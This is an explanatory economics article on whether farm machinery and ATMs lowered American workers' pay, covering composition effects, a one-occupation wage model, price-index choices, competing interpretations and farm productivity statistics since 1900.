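# Farm machinery, cash machines and real wages in the United States

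## What it means for technology to reduce pay

One of the oldest disputes in labour economics is whether machines that let each worker produce more also lower that worker's pay. The Luddites, English textile artisans of the early nineteenth century, attacked machines over it. In the United States, people often cite two cases, farm work and bank tellers, for opposite conclusions.

Agriculture employed 64 percent of the American workforce in 1850, 38 percent in 1900 and 2.4 percent in 2000, according to Olmstead's chapter *Agriculture* in *Historical Statistics of the United States*. The typical farm worker in 2000 produced more than fifteen times as much as one in 1900. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, the economist David Autor (2015) gives slightly different shares for the twentieth century, 41 percent falling to 2 percent, and attributes most of the fall to technology.

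Banks began installing automatic teller machines (ATMs) in the 1970s. The number of ATMs in the United States rose from roughly 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. Autor, citing work by the economist James Bessen, reports that the number of human tellers still rose, from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

These figures don't measure wages, though readers often infer wages from them. An occupation can lose most of its workers without its pay falling, and one that keeps its workers may still pay them poorly. A precise definition of "reduced pay" helps explain why.

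### Four questions about pay

At least four different questions hide in the phrase:

- Did the real wage in the occupation fall? (The real wage is pay adjusted for changes in consumer prices.)
- Did the relative wage fall, meaning pay in the occupation divided by pay in another occupation, or by the median for all workers?
- Did the people who lost their jobs earn less afterwards?
- Was pay lower than it would have been without the technology? This calls for a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened to the same workers had the technology never arrived.

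A hypothetical office shows how much the answers can differ. It employs ten clerks, five senior ones at $30 an hour and five junior ones at $20, in a town where the median wage is $25. The office buys software that does the junior clerks' work and lays off all five. They find warehouse jobs at $21. Over the next ten years, consumer prices stay flat and the town's median wage rises to $32. Without the software, the office would have kept all ten clerks and raised each one's pay by 20 percent to retain them as other wages rose.

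| Hourly pay | At the start | Ten years on, with software | Ten years on, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five senior clerks | $30 | $30 | $36 |
| Five junior clerks | $20 | $21 (in the warehouse) | $24 |
| Average for clerks | $25 | $30 | $30 |
| Median for the town | $25 | $32 | $32 |

The average real wage of clerks rose by a fifth, although no clerk got a raise. This is a composition effect, a change in average pay that comes from a change in who holds the job. The clerks' relative wage fell from 1.00 to 0.94 of the town's median. The people who lost their jobs earn 5 percent more than before. All ten workers earn less than they would have without the software, the senior clerks by 17 percent and the junior ones by 12.5 percent. A researcher who compared only the average pay of clerks with and without the software would find $30 in both cases and report no effect.

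Composition effects of this size appear in real statistics. In the second quarter of 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, the median weekly earnings of American full-time workers were 10.4 percent higher than a year earlier. Crust, Daly and Hobijn (2020), in *The Illusion of Wage Growth*, traced the jump to layoffs among the low-paid. Among people who had worked full-time throughout the year, earnings growth was almost 8 percentage points lower. Technology did not cause the jump, but the same arithmetic raises median pay in any occupation that loses its lowest-paid workers first and lowers it in one that hires many beginners.

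The best American evidence on technology itself follows individual workers. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) matched the text of patents to descriptions of job tasks, then tracked workers through Social Security earnings records from 1978 to 2016. When labour-saving inventions arrived, workers already in the exposed jobs lost significantly more than average earnings in their occupation and industry suggested, because those averages cover whoever holds the jobs at the time, including newcomers and excluding people who have left. Inventions that made labour more useful raised the total wage bill, mostly through hiring, and barely changed average earnings. But new entrants gained while incumbents lost, especially older and better-paid ones. Whether tellers' average pay held up is therefore a separate question from whether the people who were tellers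 in 1985 did well, and evidence on one is weak evidence on the other.

Displaced workers can also fare differently from the generation after them. When American telephone companies mechanised their switchboards, existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work a decade later. Later cohorts of young women were about as likely to be employed as before, because growth in clerical and service jobs made up for the lost operator jobs (Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*). Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the earnings decline after job loss to technological change. In their account, the old occupation comes to require skills the worker lacks, so the worker moves to one that still uses the old skills but pays less.

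Researchers can't observe what workers would have earned had a technology not arrived, so they look for a comparison group. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) compared Swedish workers whose 1985 occupations later shrank with workers of similar age, education, income and location whose occupations did not. Over the following decades, the first group earned 2 to 5 percent less in total. Those who had started in the bottom third of their occupation's pay lost 8 to 11 percent. Median real wages in Sweden were growing by around 1.8 percent a year at the time, so a typical worker could fall behind the comparison group and still take home more each year. Sweden's heavy spending on retraining may have limited the losses, though the same researchers' less precise estimates for the United States were similarly modest. A comparison group is harder to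 find for American farming because it employed more than a third of the workforce.

### A model of one occupation

A small model connects productivity, jobs and pay. Most of it comes from Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. An occupation employs L workers, each producing A units, so output is

q = A × L.

A is labour productivity. If labour is the only cost and firms compete, the price of a unit is what the labour in it costs:

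p = w / A,

where w is the wage. A worker who earns $30 an hour and makes ten units an hour puts $3 of labour into each.

The rest depends on two elasticities. Demand elasticity, e, is the percentage rise in the quantity customers buy when the price falls by one percent. Demand is inelastic when e is below one. Mobility, s, is the elasticity of labour supply to the occupation, which measures how readily workers enter or leave when its pay changes. If pay falls by one percent, half a percent of the workers leave when s is 0.5, and about five percent leave when s is 5.

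Write Δ for a small proportional change. The four relationships become:

- output: Δq = ΔA + ΔL
- price: Δp = Δw − ΔA
- demand: Δq = −e × Δp
- labour supply: ΔL = s × Δw

Putting the output and price lines into the demand line gives ΔA + ΔL = −e(Δw − ΔA), or

ΔL = (e − 1)ΔA − eΔw.

Labour supply requires ΔL to equal sΔw as well. Setting the two equal and collecting the wage terms leaves

Δw = [(e − 1) / (e + s)] × ΔA.

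Whether the wage rises or falls depends only on e, the elasticity of demand. If demand is elastic, customers buy so much more at the lower price that firms need more workers, even though each unit takes fewer, and the wage rises. If demand is inelastic, the wage falls. Mobility is in the denominator, so it affects only the size of the change.

Bessen's result is that productivity raises employment when e exceeds one and lowers it otherwise. The formula reproduces this as a limiting case. As s grows without bound, the wage stops changing and ΔL becomes (e − 1)ΔA. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016), which uses the ATM as an example, explicitly holds wages constant, on the grounds that a change in one occupation barely affects demand for labour as a whole. That is a sensible way to study employment, but it means the paper can't show what happened to tellers' pay.

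A 50 percent rise in productivity is too large for simple multiplication by the fraction, which would overstate the change in the wage. With constant elasticities, the ratio of the new wage to the old one is exactly 1.5 raised to the power (e − 1)/(e + s). For e = 0.3 and s = 0.5, the power is −0.875, so the new wage is 0.70 of the old one.

| Demand elasticity (e) | Mobility (s) | Wage | Employment | Price of the product |
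|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −30% | −16% | −53% |
| 0.3 | 5 | −5% | −23% | −37% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | +11% | +5% | −26% |
| 1.5 | 5 | +3% | +17% | −31% |

In the two rows with inelastic demand, the occupation that loses more of its workers has a much smaller pay cut, because people leave until those who remain are paid nearly as well as they would be elsewhere. When workers can't easily move to other work, fewer leave and pay falls more.

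Many workers can therefore leave an occupation even when its pay falls only slightly, so the size of a pay cut can't be inferred from job losses alone. A 23 percent fall in employment means a 5 percent pay cut if s is 5, but a cut of about 41 percent if s is 0.5. Nor does job growth show how much pay has risen. In the bottom row, employment rises 17 percent but pay hardly moves, because competition from newcomers removes most of the gain. Autor cites an extreme case from American real estate, where rising house prices drew in so many new brokers that average earnings in the trade did not rise.

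Mobility varies enough in practice to matter. *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous* (Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique, 2025) estimated it for German occupations from the rate at which workers switched between them. Mobility was lower in occupations with more licensing and other barriers to entry. Between 1985 and 2010, these differences helped explain why some occupations adjusted mainly through jobs and others mainly through wages, and they accounted for more than 20 percent of the variation in employment growth. Treating s as a fixed trait is risky, however, because demand tended to fall at the same time in occupations that were close substitutes, so the occupations workers could most easily move to were often declining too.

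Demand elasticity also changes over time. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Bessen argues that when cloth was expensive, most households went without much of what they wanted, so each price cut led them to buy more. Once they owned enough shirts and curtains, further cuts added little to sales. The number of production workers in broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of the later losses. Households similarly spent a shrinking share of their income on food as farm productivity soared. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whether higher output per worker from AI raises or lowers jobs and wages also depends on how far demand expands.

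Applying the formula to the four questions takes one more step, because the formula holds pay in other jobs fixed, and over a long period that pay changes. Suppose workers compare the occupation's wage with the wage outside it, and the outside wage doubles in real terms for unrelated reasons while productivity in the occupation rises by 50 percent. With e at 0.3 and s at 5, the occupation's real wage rises by 82 percent but falls by 9 percent relative to pay in other jobs. Without the productivity gain, the real wage would have risen by 92 percent, so the technology has left it about 5 percent lower, the same figure as in the table. A chart of the real wage would accurately show a long rise, but it would not show the effect of the technology.

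### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the cost of machines. In the earlier example, a worker's labour adds $3 to the price of each unit, and a 50 percent productivity gain cuts that to $2, a third less. If the machine costs 50 cents a unit, the price falls only to $2.50, or 17 percent. Sales then grow less, so firms need fewer workers than the formula implies and the pressure on pay is worse. Farming is a clear case, since Olmstead describes a growing dependence on inputs bought from outside the farm. Many people on farms were also operators, who earn what is left after costs instead of a wage, so falling crop prices and payments on a tractor loan both directly reduced their income.

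In the model, the work also stays the same, so the same people can do it before and after, though in practice they often cannot. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two clerical occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Software took over the simpler bookkeeping of accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Software took over the more skilled tasks of stock and inventory clerks and left them counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. The number of these clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their typical real wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour.

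In the basic model, jobs and pay always move together, but in both of these occupations they moved in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson argue that a change in the expertise a job requires acts like a shift in labour supply, because it widens or narrows the pool of people able to do the job. They found the same pattern across 303 occupations, so these two are unlikely to be exceptions. They concede that saturated demand could also have reduced the number of accounting clerks, but saturation alone would have lowered the clerks' pay too, so it cannot fully explain the change.

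Changes in skill also make productivity harder to measure. American farmers had far more schooling in 2000 than in 1900, so an hour of farm work was not quite the same thing at the two dates. According to Olmstead's chapter, raw head counts may overstate the decline in labour input.

Technology can also move work from one occupation to another. Desktop publishing let graphic designers do what typesetters had done, and there are now fewer typesetters and more designers. The formula applies only if some human work remains, which has been a safe assumption for most of the computer age. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen (2016) found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation.

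The last omission works in workers' favour, because they are also consumers and the product gets cheaper. In the table's second row, the wage falls by 5 percent while the price of the product falls by 37 percent. If the product is food and the worker's family spends 30 percent of its budget on it, their cost of living drops by about 11 percent and the real wage ends up roughly 7 percent higher. For a bank teller, the offset is close to nothing, because banking is a tiny part of anyone's budget. For basic goods, the offset can be very large over time. The inflation-adjusted price of cotton cloth fell about a thousandfold between 1810 and 2011, according to Bessen's figures. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), an essay published by AI Frontiers, uses price effects to argue that automation could be good news for workers, but only if the machines vastly outperform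 them.

### Which prices to adjust by

The measured change in real wages depends on which price index is used to adjust for inflation. The median American weekly wage was $482 at the end of 1999 and $1,040 at the end of 2025. Pew Research Center adjusted these figures using four indexes. The real gain was 12 percent with the main Consumer Price Index (CPI), 11 percent with a version that applies current methods to past years, 20 percent with the "chained" CPI, and 22 percent with the index of Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCE).

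Critics of the main CPI argue that it is slow to reflect changes in what people buy. When steak gets more expensive and shoppers switch to chicken, an index that still gives steak too much weight overstates inflation. Brookings' *Have workers gotten a raise?* explains that the CPI tracks what households pay out of pocket, while the PCE index includes spending on their behalf that they do not pay for directly. The CPI's narrower scope is arguably an advantage for measuring what a paycheck would buy.

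Whether real pay rose or fell sometimes depends on the price index. Between 1979 and 1996, the real median hourly wage fell by 2.3 percent on the retroactive CPI but rose by 0.5 percent on the PCE index, according to *Wage growth is slow regardless of which deflator is used*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. By 2005, the gain since 1979 was 9.5 percent on the retroactive CPI and 17.9 percent on the PCE index.

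The problem grows with the length of time being compared. In Pew's figures, the main CPI rises faster than the PCE index by about a third of a percentage point a year, which would compound to around 40 percent over a century. No single consistent index covers the whole period, either. The Census Bureau (2025) uses the chained CPI for incomes from 2000 onward and three older series for the years before. The choice of index alone could therefore make a group's real wage appear to rise or fall by 10 percent over several decades. Relative wages avoid this problem because dividing both the occupation's pay and the median by the same index leaves their ratio unchanged.

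## Three readings of the farm and bank-teller record

Most people who cite the farm and teller cases agree on what happened to output and jobs, but disagree about what happened to pay and why. Optimists think higher productivity made the affected workers better off. Critics think those workers were left worse off while consumers, landowners and banks gained. Sceptics doubt that the technology determined how workers fared, and point instead to how easily people could change jobs, what governments did and how employers used the machines. These labels fit the arguments better than the people, since several of the economists involved provide material for more than one side.

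### Optimists: productivity raised pay

Optimists argue from three premises:

1. Higher productivity makes a product cheaper, which raises the real income of everyone who buys it.
2. People who leave a shrinking occupation find better work, because customers spend what they save on other things and that spending creates jobs.
3. A machine usually takes over only part of a job, and the rest of the job becomes more valuable.

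They conclude that workers gain as shoppers and again as earners, whether they stay in the occupation or leave it.

Farming is their main evidence for cheaper goods and better jobs. In *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century*, the agricultural economist Bruce Gardner (2002) calls the farm record "on balance a great success story". The average household spent 22 percent of its disposable income on food eaten at home in 1950 and 7 percent in 1998. Rising incomes and restaurant meals probably explain part of that fall, but the real price of farm products also dropped by half over the century.

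Autor points out that when a product gets cheaper and people buy little more of it, they can spend the money they save on other things. Between 1940 and 1980, farm work's share of American jobs shrank by almost four percentage points a decade, while the share of professional, technical and managerial jobs grew by three. He also calculates that an average worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. But these figures describe the whole workforce and don't show that former farm hands got the professional jobs.

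Gardner explains the rise in farm families' incomes with what he calls the integrated labour market view. If farm people can take jobs in town, farms have to match what town employers pay for the same skills. Better farm technology then changes how many people farm but not, in the long run, what they earn. In the one-occupation model, this is the case where mobility is very high and the wage barely moves. Farm household incomes were well below nonfarm incomes in the first half of the century and had caught up by the 1990s, and Gardner attributes most of this to the nonfarm economy. His account supports the claim that people moved to better jobs, but it weakens the claim that tractors raised their drivers' pay, because it implies that pay would have risen anyway.

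Gardner's best evidence that productivity itself helped farmers comes from land prices. Workers can leave farming, so their pay largely reflects conditions elsewhere, but most farmland has few other uses. If technology had made farming less rewarding, land should have become cheaper. Instead, its real price more than doubled in the three decades after 1940. Gardner considers this perhaps the best simple indicator that the productivity boom was good for farmers, though he allows that subsidies or foreign demand could also have raised the return on land. The higher price also benefited only landowners, not hired hands or sharecroppers, who usually worked a landlord's fields for a share of the crop.

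For tellers, optimists rely on Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015). Bessen argues that the jobs survived because ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and because the work that ATMs could not do became more valuable. Tellers moved from counting cash to "relationship banking", which means getting to know customers, particularly small businesses, and selling them other services.

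Autor uses a model by the economist Michael Kremer to explain why the tasks left to people should gain value. Kremer named it after the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, because in the model a single failed step ruins the whole product. Suppose serving a bank customer takes five steps, and the customer stays only if all five go right. If four of the steps each go right 80 percent of the time, all four go right 41 percent of the time. A teller who improves the fifth step from 80 to 90 percent then raises the bank's success rate by about 4 percentage points. If machines make the other four steps 99 percent reliable, the same improvement adds almost 10 points, so the teller's skill is worth more than twice as much to the bank.

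Banks may not pay tellers more for selling. Autor warns against treating tellers as a typical case. He writes that a teller who can count money but can't sell is unlikely to do well in a modern bank, and that newcomers may compete away the gains of tellers who can sell, as they did among real estate brokers.

Bessen offers a historical precedent for rising pay. Power looms eliminated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet weavers' wages rose sharply relative to other workers' wages in the late nineteenth century, because coordinating several looms was a valuable skill. But factory wages first stagnated for decades, until employers and schools standardised the skills and the training.

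He thinks something similar is happening with computers. The average worker "has seen stagnant wages", and technology has increased inequality. Among graphic designers, the best-paid tenth earn six-figure salaries, while the median wage has stagnated for 30 years. In office occupations generally, pay near the top has grown much faster than pay in the middle. The economist Gary Burtless objects that if skills were scarce, employers would raise pay to attract them. Bessen answers that they do, but only for the minority who have learned the new skills. Bessen is the author optimists cite most often on ATMs, but he was much less optimistic about ordinary workers' pay than about the number of jobs.

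### Critics: workers paid for other people's gains

Willard Cochrane, another agricultural economist, reviewed the years from 1920 to 1990 and found that the winners were urban consumers and the few farmers who adopted new methods first. He wrote that rapid technological advance had been "a nightmare" for the rest of American farmers, in a passage that Gardner quotes and disputes.

The argument starts with inelastic demand. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so a larger harvest can bring in less money. If the demand elasticity is 0.3, the price must fall by about 27 percent for farmers to sell a harvest 10 percent larger, which cuts their total receipts by a fifth. Gardner accepts that every study of total American food demand suggests it is inelastic, and that consumers then get all the benefit of new technology at farmers' expense. Exports are the main exception, because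 foreign buyers can switch from other countries' crops to American ones when the price falls.

Each farmer still has good reason to buy the machine, since early adopters profit until the others catch up and crop prices drop. Cochrane called this process a treadmill. An investment that pays off for one farm, or even one state, can hurt farmers as a whole. In a 1966 study that Gardner describes, the economists T. D. Wallace and D. M. Hoover found that a state's spending on farm research raised the returns to farm labour in that state, assuming crop prices stayed the same. They estimated that if every state did the research and demand was inelastic, prices would fall and so would the returns to farm labour.

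Critics also argue that nobody compensated the people who lost work. Their best-known example is the tomato harvester that the University of California helped develop. About 50,000 people worked in the state's tomato harvest in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972, according to The Nation's *The Farm Workers’ Next Battle*. Growers then planted more tomatoes and employment recovered to 27,000 by 1976, but electronic sorting machines soon threatened thousands of those jobs too. In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, Schmitz and Seckler (1970) estimated that the harvester's benefits could easily have covered the displaced pickers' lost wages. They noted that the pickers had no organisation to press for payment and got nothing.

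Public funding of the research sharpened the grievance. In *Hard Tomatoes, Hard Times*, Hightower accused the land-grant colleges, the public institutions behind much American farm research, of spending tax money almost solely on work that profited large corporations. Science for the People, a magazine by activist scientists, reported that legal-aid lawyers had sued to stop the University of California from using public funds for research that would reduce farm jobs. The United Farm Workers union asked state legislators to halt such research until someone had studied its social effects and the state had arranged to compensate displaced workers. According to the magazine's *No Hands Touch the Land*, a vice-president of the university admitted that none of its 1,500 agricultural scientists was analysing those effects.

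In cotton, the critics point to people who had even less to fall back on. Until the Second World War, more than 1.5 million Black and white tenants in the South made a meagre living from sharecropping, a system that has since almost disappeared. Black farmers had the heaviest losses. Gardner counts almost a million farms run by African Americans in the South before the Depression and about 20,000 at the end of the century. Hutchins and De Marinis (2025), in *King and Cochrane*, argue that racial discrimination in policies on land, education and financial assistance made it harder for Black farmers to keep up with Cochrane's treadmill. If they are right, machinery alone can't explain why Black farmers lost the most.

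For a general theory of why productivity can rise while workers lose, critics can turn to Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*. They treat production as a set of tasks, of which people do some and machines do the rest. They measure demand for labour by the wage bill, the total amount that employers pay for it:

wage bill = value added × labour's share of value added.

Automation lowers costs and so raises value added, which increases demand for labour in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). It also transfers tasks from people to machines, which lowers labour's share of value added (the displacement effect).

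Suppose an industry has value added of $100 million and workers receive 60 percent of it. New machines take over a sixth of the workers' tasks, and labour's share drops to 50 percent. Value added now has to rise by 20 percent, to $120 million, to keep the wage bill at $60 million. If the machines are far cheaper than the people they replace, value added might rise to $130 million, and the wage bill would grow to $65 million. If the machines are only slightly cheaper, value added might reach $103 million, and the wage bill would shrink to $51.5 million.

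Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant inventions than about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which replace people without saving much money. The risk is greatest where wages were already low. Field hands were poorly paid and tellers arguably were too, although Acemoglu and Restrepo don't discuss tellers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's own account of early farm machinery only partly supports the critics. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of agricultural value added fell from 33 to 17 percent. But demand for labour rose across the economy. Activity moved from farming into industry, which spent a larger share of its income on labour, and labour's share within industry rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute that increase to new kinds of work in factories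 and offices, and call the result a reinstatement effect.

They estimate that from 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement increased it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent. People who left farms after the war therefore entered an economy that created new tasks about as fast as machines took over old ones, but most ATMs were installed after task creation had fallen behind.

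Acemoglu and Restrepo infer both effects from movements in labour's share that changes in wages and the cost of capital can't explain, and they assume competitive markets. If employers gained bargaining power over workers, the method would count the result as displacement. The postwar estimates also leave out self-employment income, and therefore most farm operators. Nor do they model how much of a fall in the wage bill comes from fewer jobs and how much from lower pay. But according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, wages come under downward pressure when displacement exceeds the productivity effect.

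Critics can accept everything Bessen reports about the number of teller jobs and still argue that the work stayed poorly paid, since a bank that earns more from tellers' sales does not have to share the extra income with them. They conclude that buyers and owners got the gains in both farming and banking, while the workers who adjusted were paid less, lost their jobs or saw no improvement.

Gardner's reply on small farmers is good but limited. In the 1990s, households on farms with annual sales below $50,000 had an average income of $38,200, most of it from jobs off the farm, against $42,500 for all farm households. He thinks these people were better described as part-time farmers than as victims of a nightmare. But the average covers only families who still had a farm, so it leaves out a family that went bankrupt in the 1950s and moved to Chicago. This is another composition effect that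 can hide losses.

### Sceptics: technology did not settle the matter

Hunter, Bernhardt and colleagues found in *It's Not Just the ATMs* (2001) that two American banks took different approaches to new technology in lower-skilled jobs, with different effects on their tellers. They conclude that technology creates opportunities to reorganise work and that managers' strategies determine what happens to jobs and earnings. The two cases cast doubt on the idea that ATMs determined what tellers earned, but they can't show how much of tellers' pay across the country depended on managers.

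Sceptics argue that farm machinery may have been a response to scarce labour rather than the reason people left farming. In the 1970s, agricultural economists, among them Yujiro Hayami, Vernon Ruttan and Hans Binswanger, developed the theory of induced innovation. They argued that when labour becomes expensive, inventors and farmers look for ways to use less of it.

Suppose a harvesting machine costs $30 an acre to run and saves 20 hours of picking. At a wage of $1.25 an hour, picking by hand costs $25 an acre, so growers don't buy the machine. Then city factories start hiring, pickers leave for better pay, and growers have to offer $1.60 to keep the rest. Hand picking now costs $32 an acre, so growers buy machines. Better wages elsewhere pulled the pickers away and machines took over their work, but someone who saw only the machines arriving and the pickers leaving would conclude that the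 machines had pushed them out. In 1967 Richard Day gave a similar account of cotton, in which rising wages stimulated the development of mechanical harvesting. Gardner finds it plausible but thinks push and pull both mattered in the cotton South.

The same example shows why the state of the labour market might affect who gains. At a wage of $1.60 an hour the machine saves a grower only $2 an acre, which makes it a so-so technology, but at $3 an hour it saves $30. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation saves more where labour is scarce and wages are high, so the productivity effect is larger and demand for labour is more likely to rise. They suggest that this could explain why robots appear to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing rapidly, than in the United States. They also use it to reinterpret the historian H. J. Habakkuk's argument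 that the nineteenth-century American economy grew fast because it was short of workers.

Scarce labour can explain why a machine arrived when it did, but the machine can still hold wages below what they would have been without it. Once the harvester is available, a grower will pay at most $1.50 an hour for hand picking, because above that wage the machine is cheaper. Pickers who would otherwise have bargained for $2 can no longer get it. The historical evidence for induced innovation is also disputed. Hayami and Ruttan found support for their theory in nineteenth-century American farming, but Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode challenged that finding in 1993.

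Public policy is the sceptics' other main explanation. The economics blog Conversable Economist adds to Bessen's account of tellers that, during the 1980s and 1990s, many states relaxed their limits on how many branches a bank could open. Autor also mentions deregulation. Some of the new branches, and the teller jobs in them, may therefore have resulted more from deregulation than from ATMs.

Governments paid for farm research, supported crop prices and admitted temporary farm workers from abroad. Gardner reads farm operators' support for importing workers as a sign of their interest in abundant labour, which helps employers but not hired workers. By contrast, Micha Gisser found in 1965 that more schooling made farm people more mobile and raised the earnings of those who remained in farm work. The campaign against the tomato harvester fits both this reading and the critics', because suing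 a university over its research budget made sense only if the university could have spent the money differently.

Gardner compared counties that grew mostly subsidised crops with counties that grew few of them, and found no support for the idea that the subsidy programmes had made a difference. His finding weakens the claim by Lee Iacocca, the head of Chrysler, that government programmes, including price supports, had created an agricultural "miracle".

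Whether displaced workers can move to other jobs also depends on the rest of the economy. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1954 that when resources are idle in the cities, keeping people in farming may be better than no work at all. On that view, a tractor that replaced a farm hand in the Depression did more harm than one that replaced a farm hand twenty years later, when he could find another job.

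Sceptics conclude that nobody can predict how a technology will affect pay without knowing about the employers, the policies and the other jobs available. On this view, technology can still have large effects, but they depend on demand and worker mobility, which laws and employers can change.

### Where the readings part

The three groups disagree partly because they are answering different questions about pay. Optimists usually cite real incomes, which rose for almost everyone over the twentieth century. Critics care more about relative pay and about the people who lost their jobs. Sceptics mostly argue about what would have happened to pay without the machines. Each group could be right about its own question, but they would still have five disagreements, all of which evidence could in principle settle.

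1. Did farm pay catch up with pay elsewhere as productivity rose? Optimists expect that it did, and Cochrane's argument implies that most farmers fell behind. Household income is a poor guide, because by the end of the century about 85 percent of the average farm household's income came from off-farm sources. The test needs the wages of hired workers, and what operators earned from farming itself.

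2. Did machines push people off farms, or did better wages pull them away? The order of events matters most here. If labour became scarce and farm wages rose before the machines arrived, pull deserves more of the credit. Machines that spread while farm wages were flat or falling would point to push.

3. What became of the people who left? A fair answer would compare them with similar people who stayed, and would look separately at sharecroppers and harvest workers, who had the least savings and schooling to take with them.

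4. Why did the number of tellers hold up? Bessen's explanation requires that banks would have opened fewer branches without ATMs. If branches multiplied mainly where states had relaxed their rules, whether or not banks there had installed many machines, deregulation is the better explanation.

5. Did tellers' pay rise relative to the median as they spent less time on cash and more on sales? Autor's complementarity argument gives a reason to expect a rise, unless newcomers with the same skills competed it away. Critics expect no lasting gain, and Hunter and colleagues' argument suggests that the answer should vary from bank to bank. Average pay alone could mislead here, since banks that wanted salespeople may have hired different people instead of paying the existing tellers more.

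## Farm productivity, farm jobs and farm pay since 1900

Until about 1940, American farming shrank mainly relative to the rest of the economy. Roughly as many people lived on farms in 1930 as in 1900, while other employment grew. Over the thirty years after 1940, the farm population fell by two-thirds as people left.

The figures below come from several official series. Most of the employment shares are from Olmstead, but the 1970 share is from *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) and the latest is from *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* (Pardey and Alston, 2024). Most of the population counts are from Gardner, and most of the farm counts are from *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy* (Effland and Dimitri, 2005).

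| Year | Farm share of employment | People living on farms | Number of farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 38% | 29.9 million | 5.7 million |
| 1930 | 22% | 30.5 million | 6.3 million |
| 1950 | 11% | 23.0 million | 5.4 million |
| 1970 | 4% | 9.7 million | 2.9 million |
| 2000 | 2.4% | 4.6 million (1990) | 2.1 million |
| Latest | 1.4% (2000–07 average) | 4.5 million (2017) | 2.1 million (2012) |

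The shares vary slightly with the definition of farm work, and counts of workers vary more. Pardey and Alston estimate that farm labour peaked at around 10.4 million worker-years between 1900 and 1910. *Farm Labor*, a summary from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), gives average farm employment of 9.9 million in 1950 and 2.8 million in 1995. *In the Long Run* (Torgerson, 2003) reports that farm employment fell dramatically relative to total employment between 1948 and 1970, and that farm employment was then fairly stable for 25 years.

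### How much more each worker produced

Gardner writes that the United States now produces seven times the farm output of 1900 with a third of the labour. That implies a 21-fold rise in output per worker, well above Olmstead's estimate of more than fifteenfold. Pardey and Alston's data for 1910 to 2007 can be used to check both the output and the labour figures.

| Estimate (start of period = 1) | Output | Labour | Output per unit of labour |
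|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner, 1900–2000 | 7 | 0.33 | 21 |
| Pardey and Alston, 1910–2007, adjusted for skill | 4.6 | 0.28 | 16.7 |
| Same output, with a plain count of workers | 4.6 | 0.17 | 28 |

Gardner's labour figure is close to the skill-adjusted one, so most of the gap between 21 and 16.7 comes from output. The different dates can't explain it, because output would have had to grow by half between 1900 and 1910, a decade in which Pardey and Alston find almost no productivity growth. The more likely cause is how the products are weighted. Statisticians add wheat to milk by multiplying each quantity by a price, and relative prices changed a lot over the century. The same problem affects inputs, where its effect can be enormous. In one comparison that Gardner cites, farm productivity rose by 61 percent between 1949 and 1991 at 1949 prices, and by 180 percent at 1991 prices.

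The table's last row uses Pardey and Alston's finding that the number of people employed on farms fell to a sixth over the century. Their own figure of 16.7 is lower because they count an hour from an educated, experienced farmer as more labour than an hour from a beginner. USDA makes a similar adjustment. If four more years of schooling raise wages by 10 percent, it counts an hour from a worker with that extra schooling as 10 percent more labour. Between 1948 and 1982, farm labour fell by 4 percent a year on USDA's old index and 3 percent a year on the adjusted one.

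The rise in farm productivity probably can't be estimated more precisely than fifteenfold to thirtyfold. The exact number matters little for the question of pay, since even a fifteenfold rise is several times larger than any plausible rise in farm wages.

### Tractors, seed, fertiliser and pickers

The tractor was the first of the major twentieth-century farm innovations to spread. American farms had about 1,000 tractors in 1910 and 920,000 in 1930, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Farms and Farm Structure*. Early models were too big for much besides ploughing and similar heavy work, and no manufacturer produced one that could cultivate between rows of growing crops until 1924. The number of combines, which cut and thresh grain in one pass, rose from 4,000 in 1920 to 190,000 in 1940. By then they were harvesting about half the wheat.

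Hybrid corn came next, spreading from almost none of Iowa's corn land in 1930 to 90 percent by 1940, though the rest of the country took until about 1960. Purchases of commercial fertiliser doubled between 1910 and 1940 and then rose eightfold over the next thirty years, partly because breeders had designed the new varieties to respond to it. J. D. Rust perfected a working mechanical cotton picker in 1928, but the country had only 107 pickers in 1945. By 1968 machines were harvesting 96 percent of the cotton crop.

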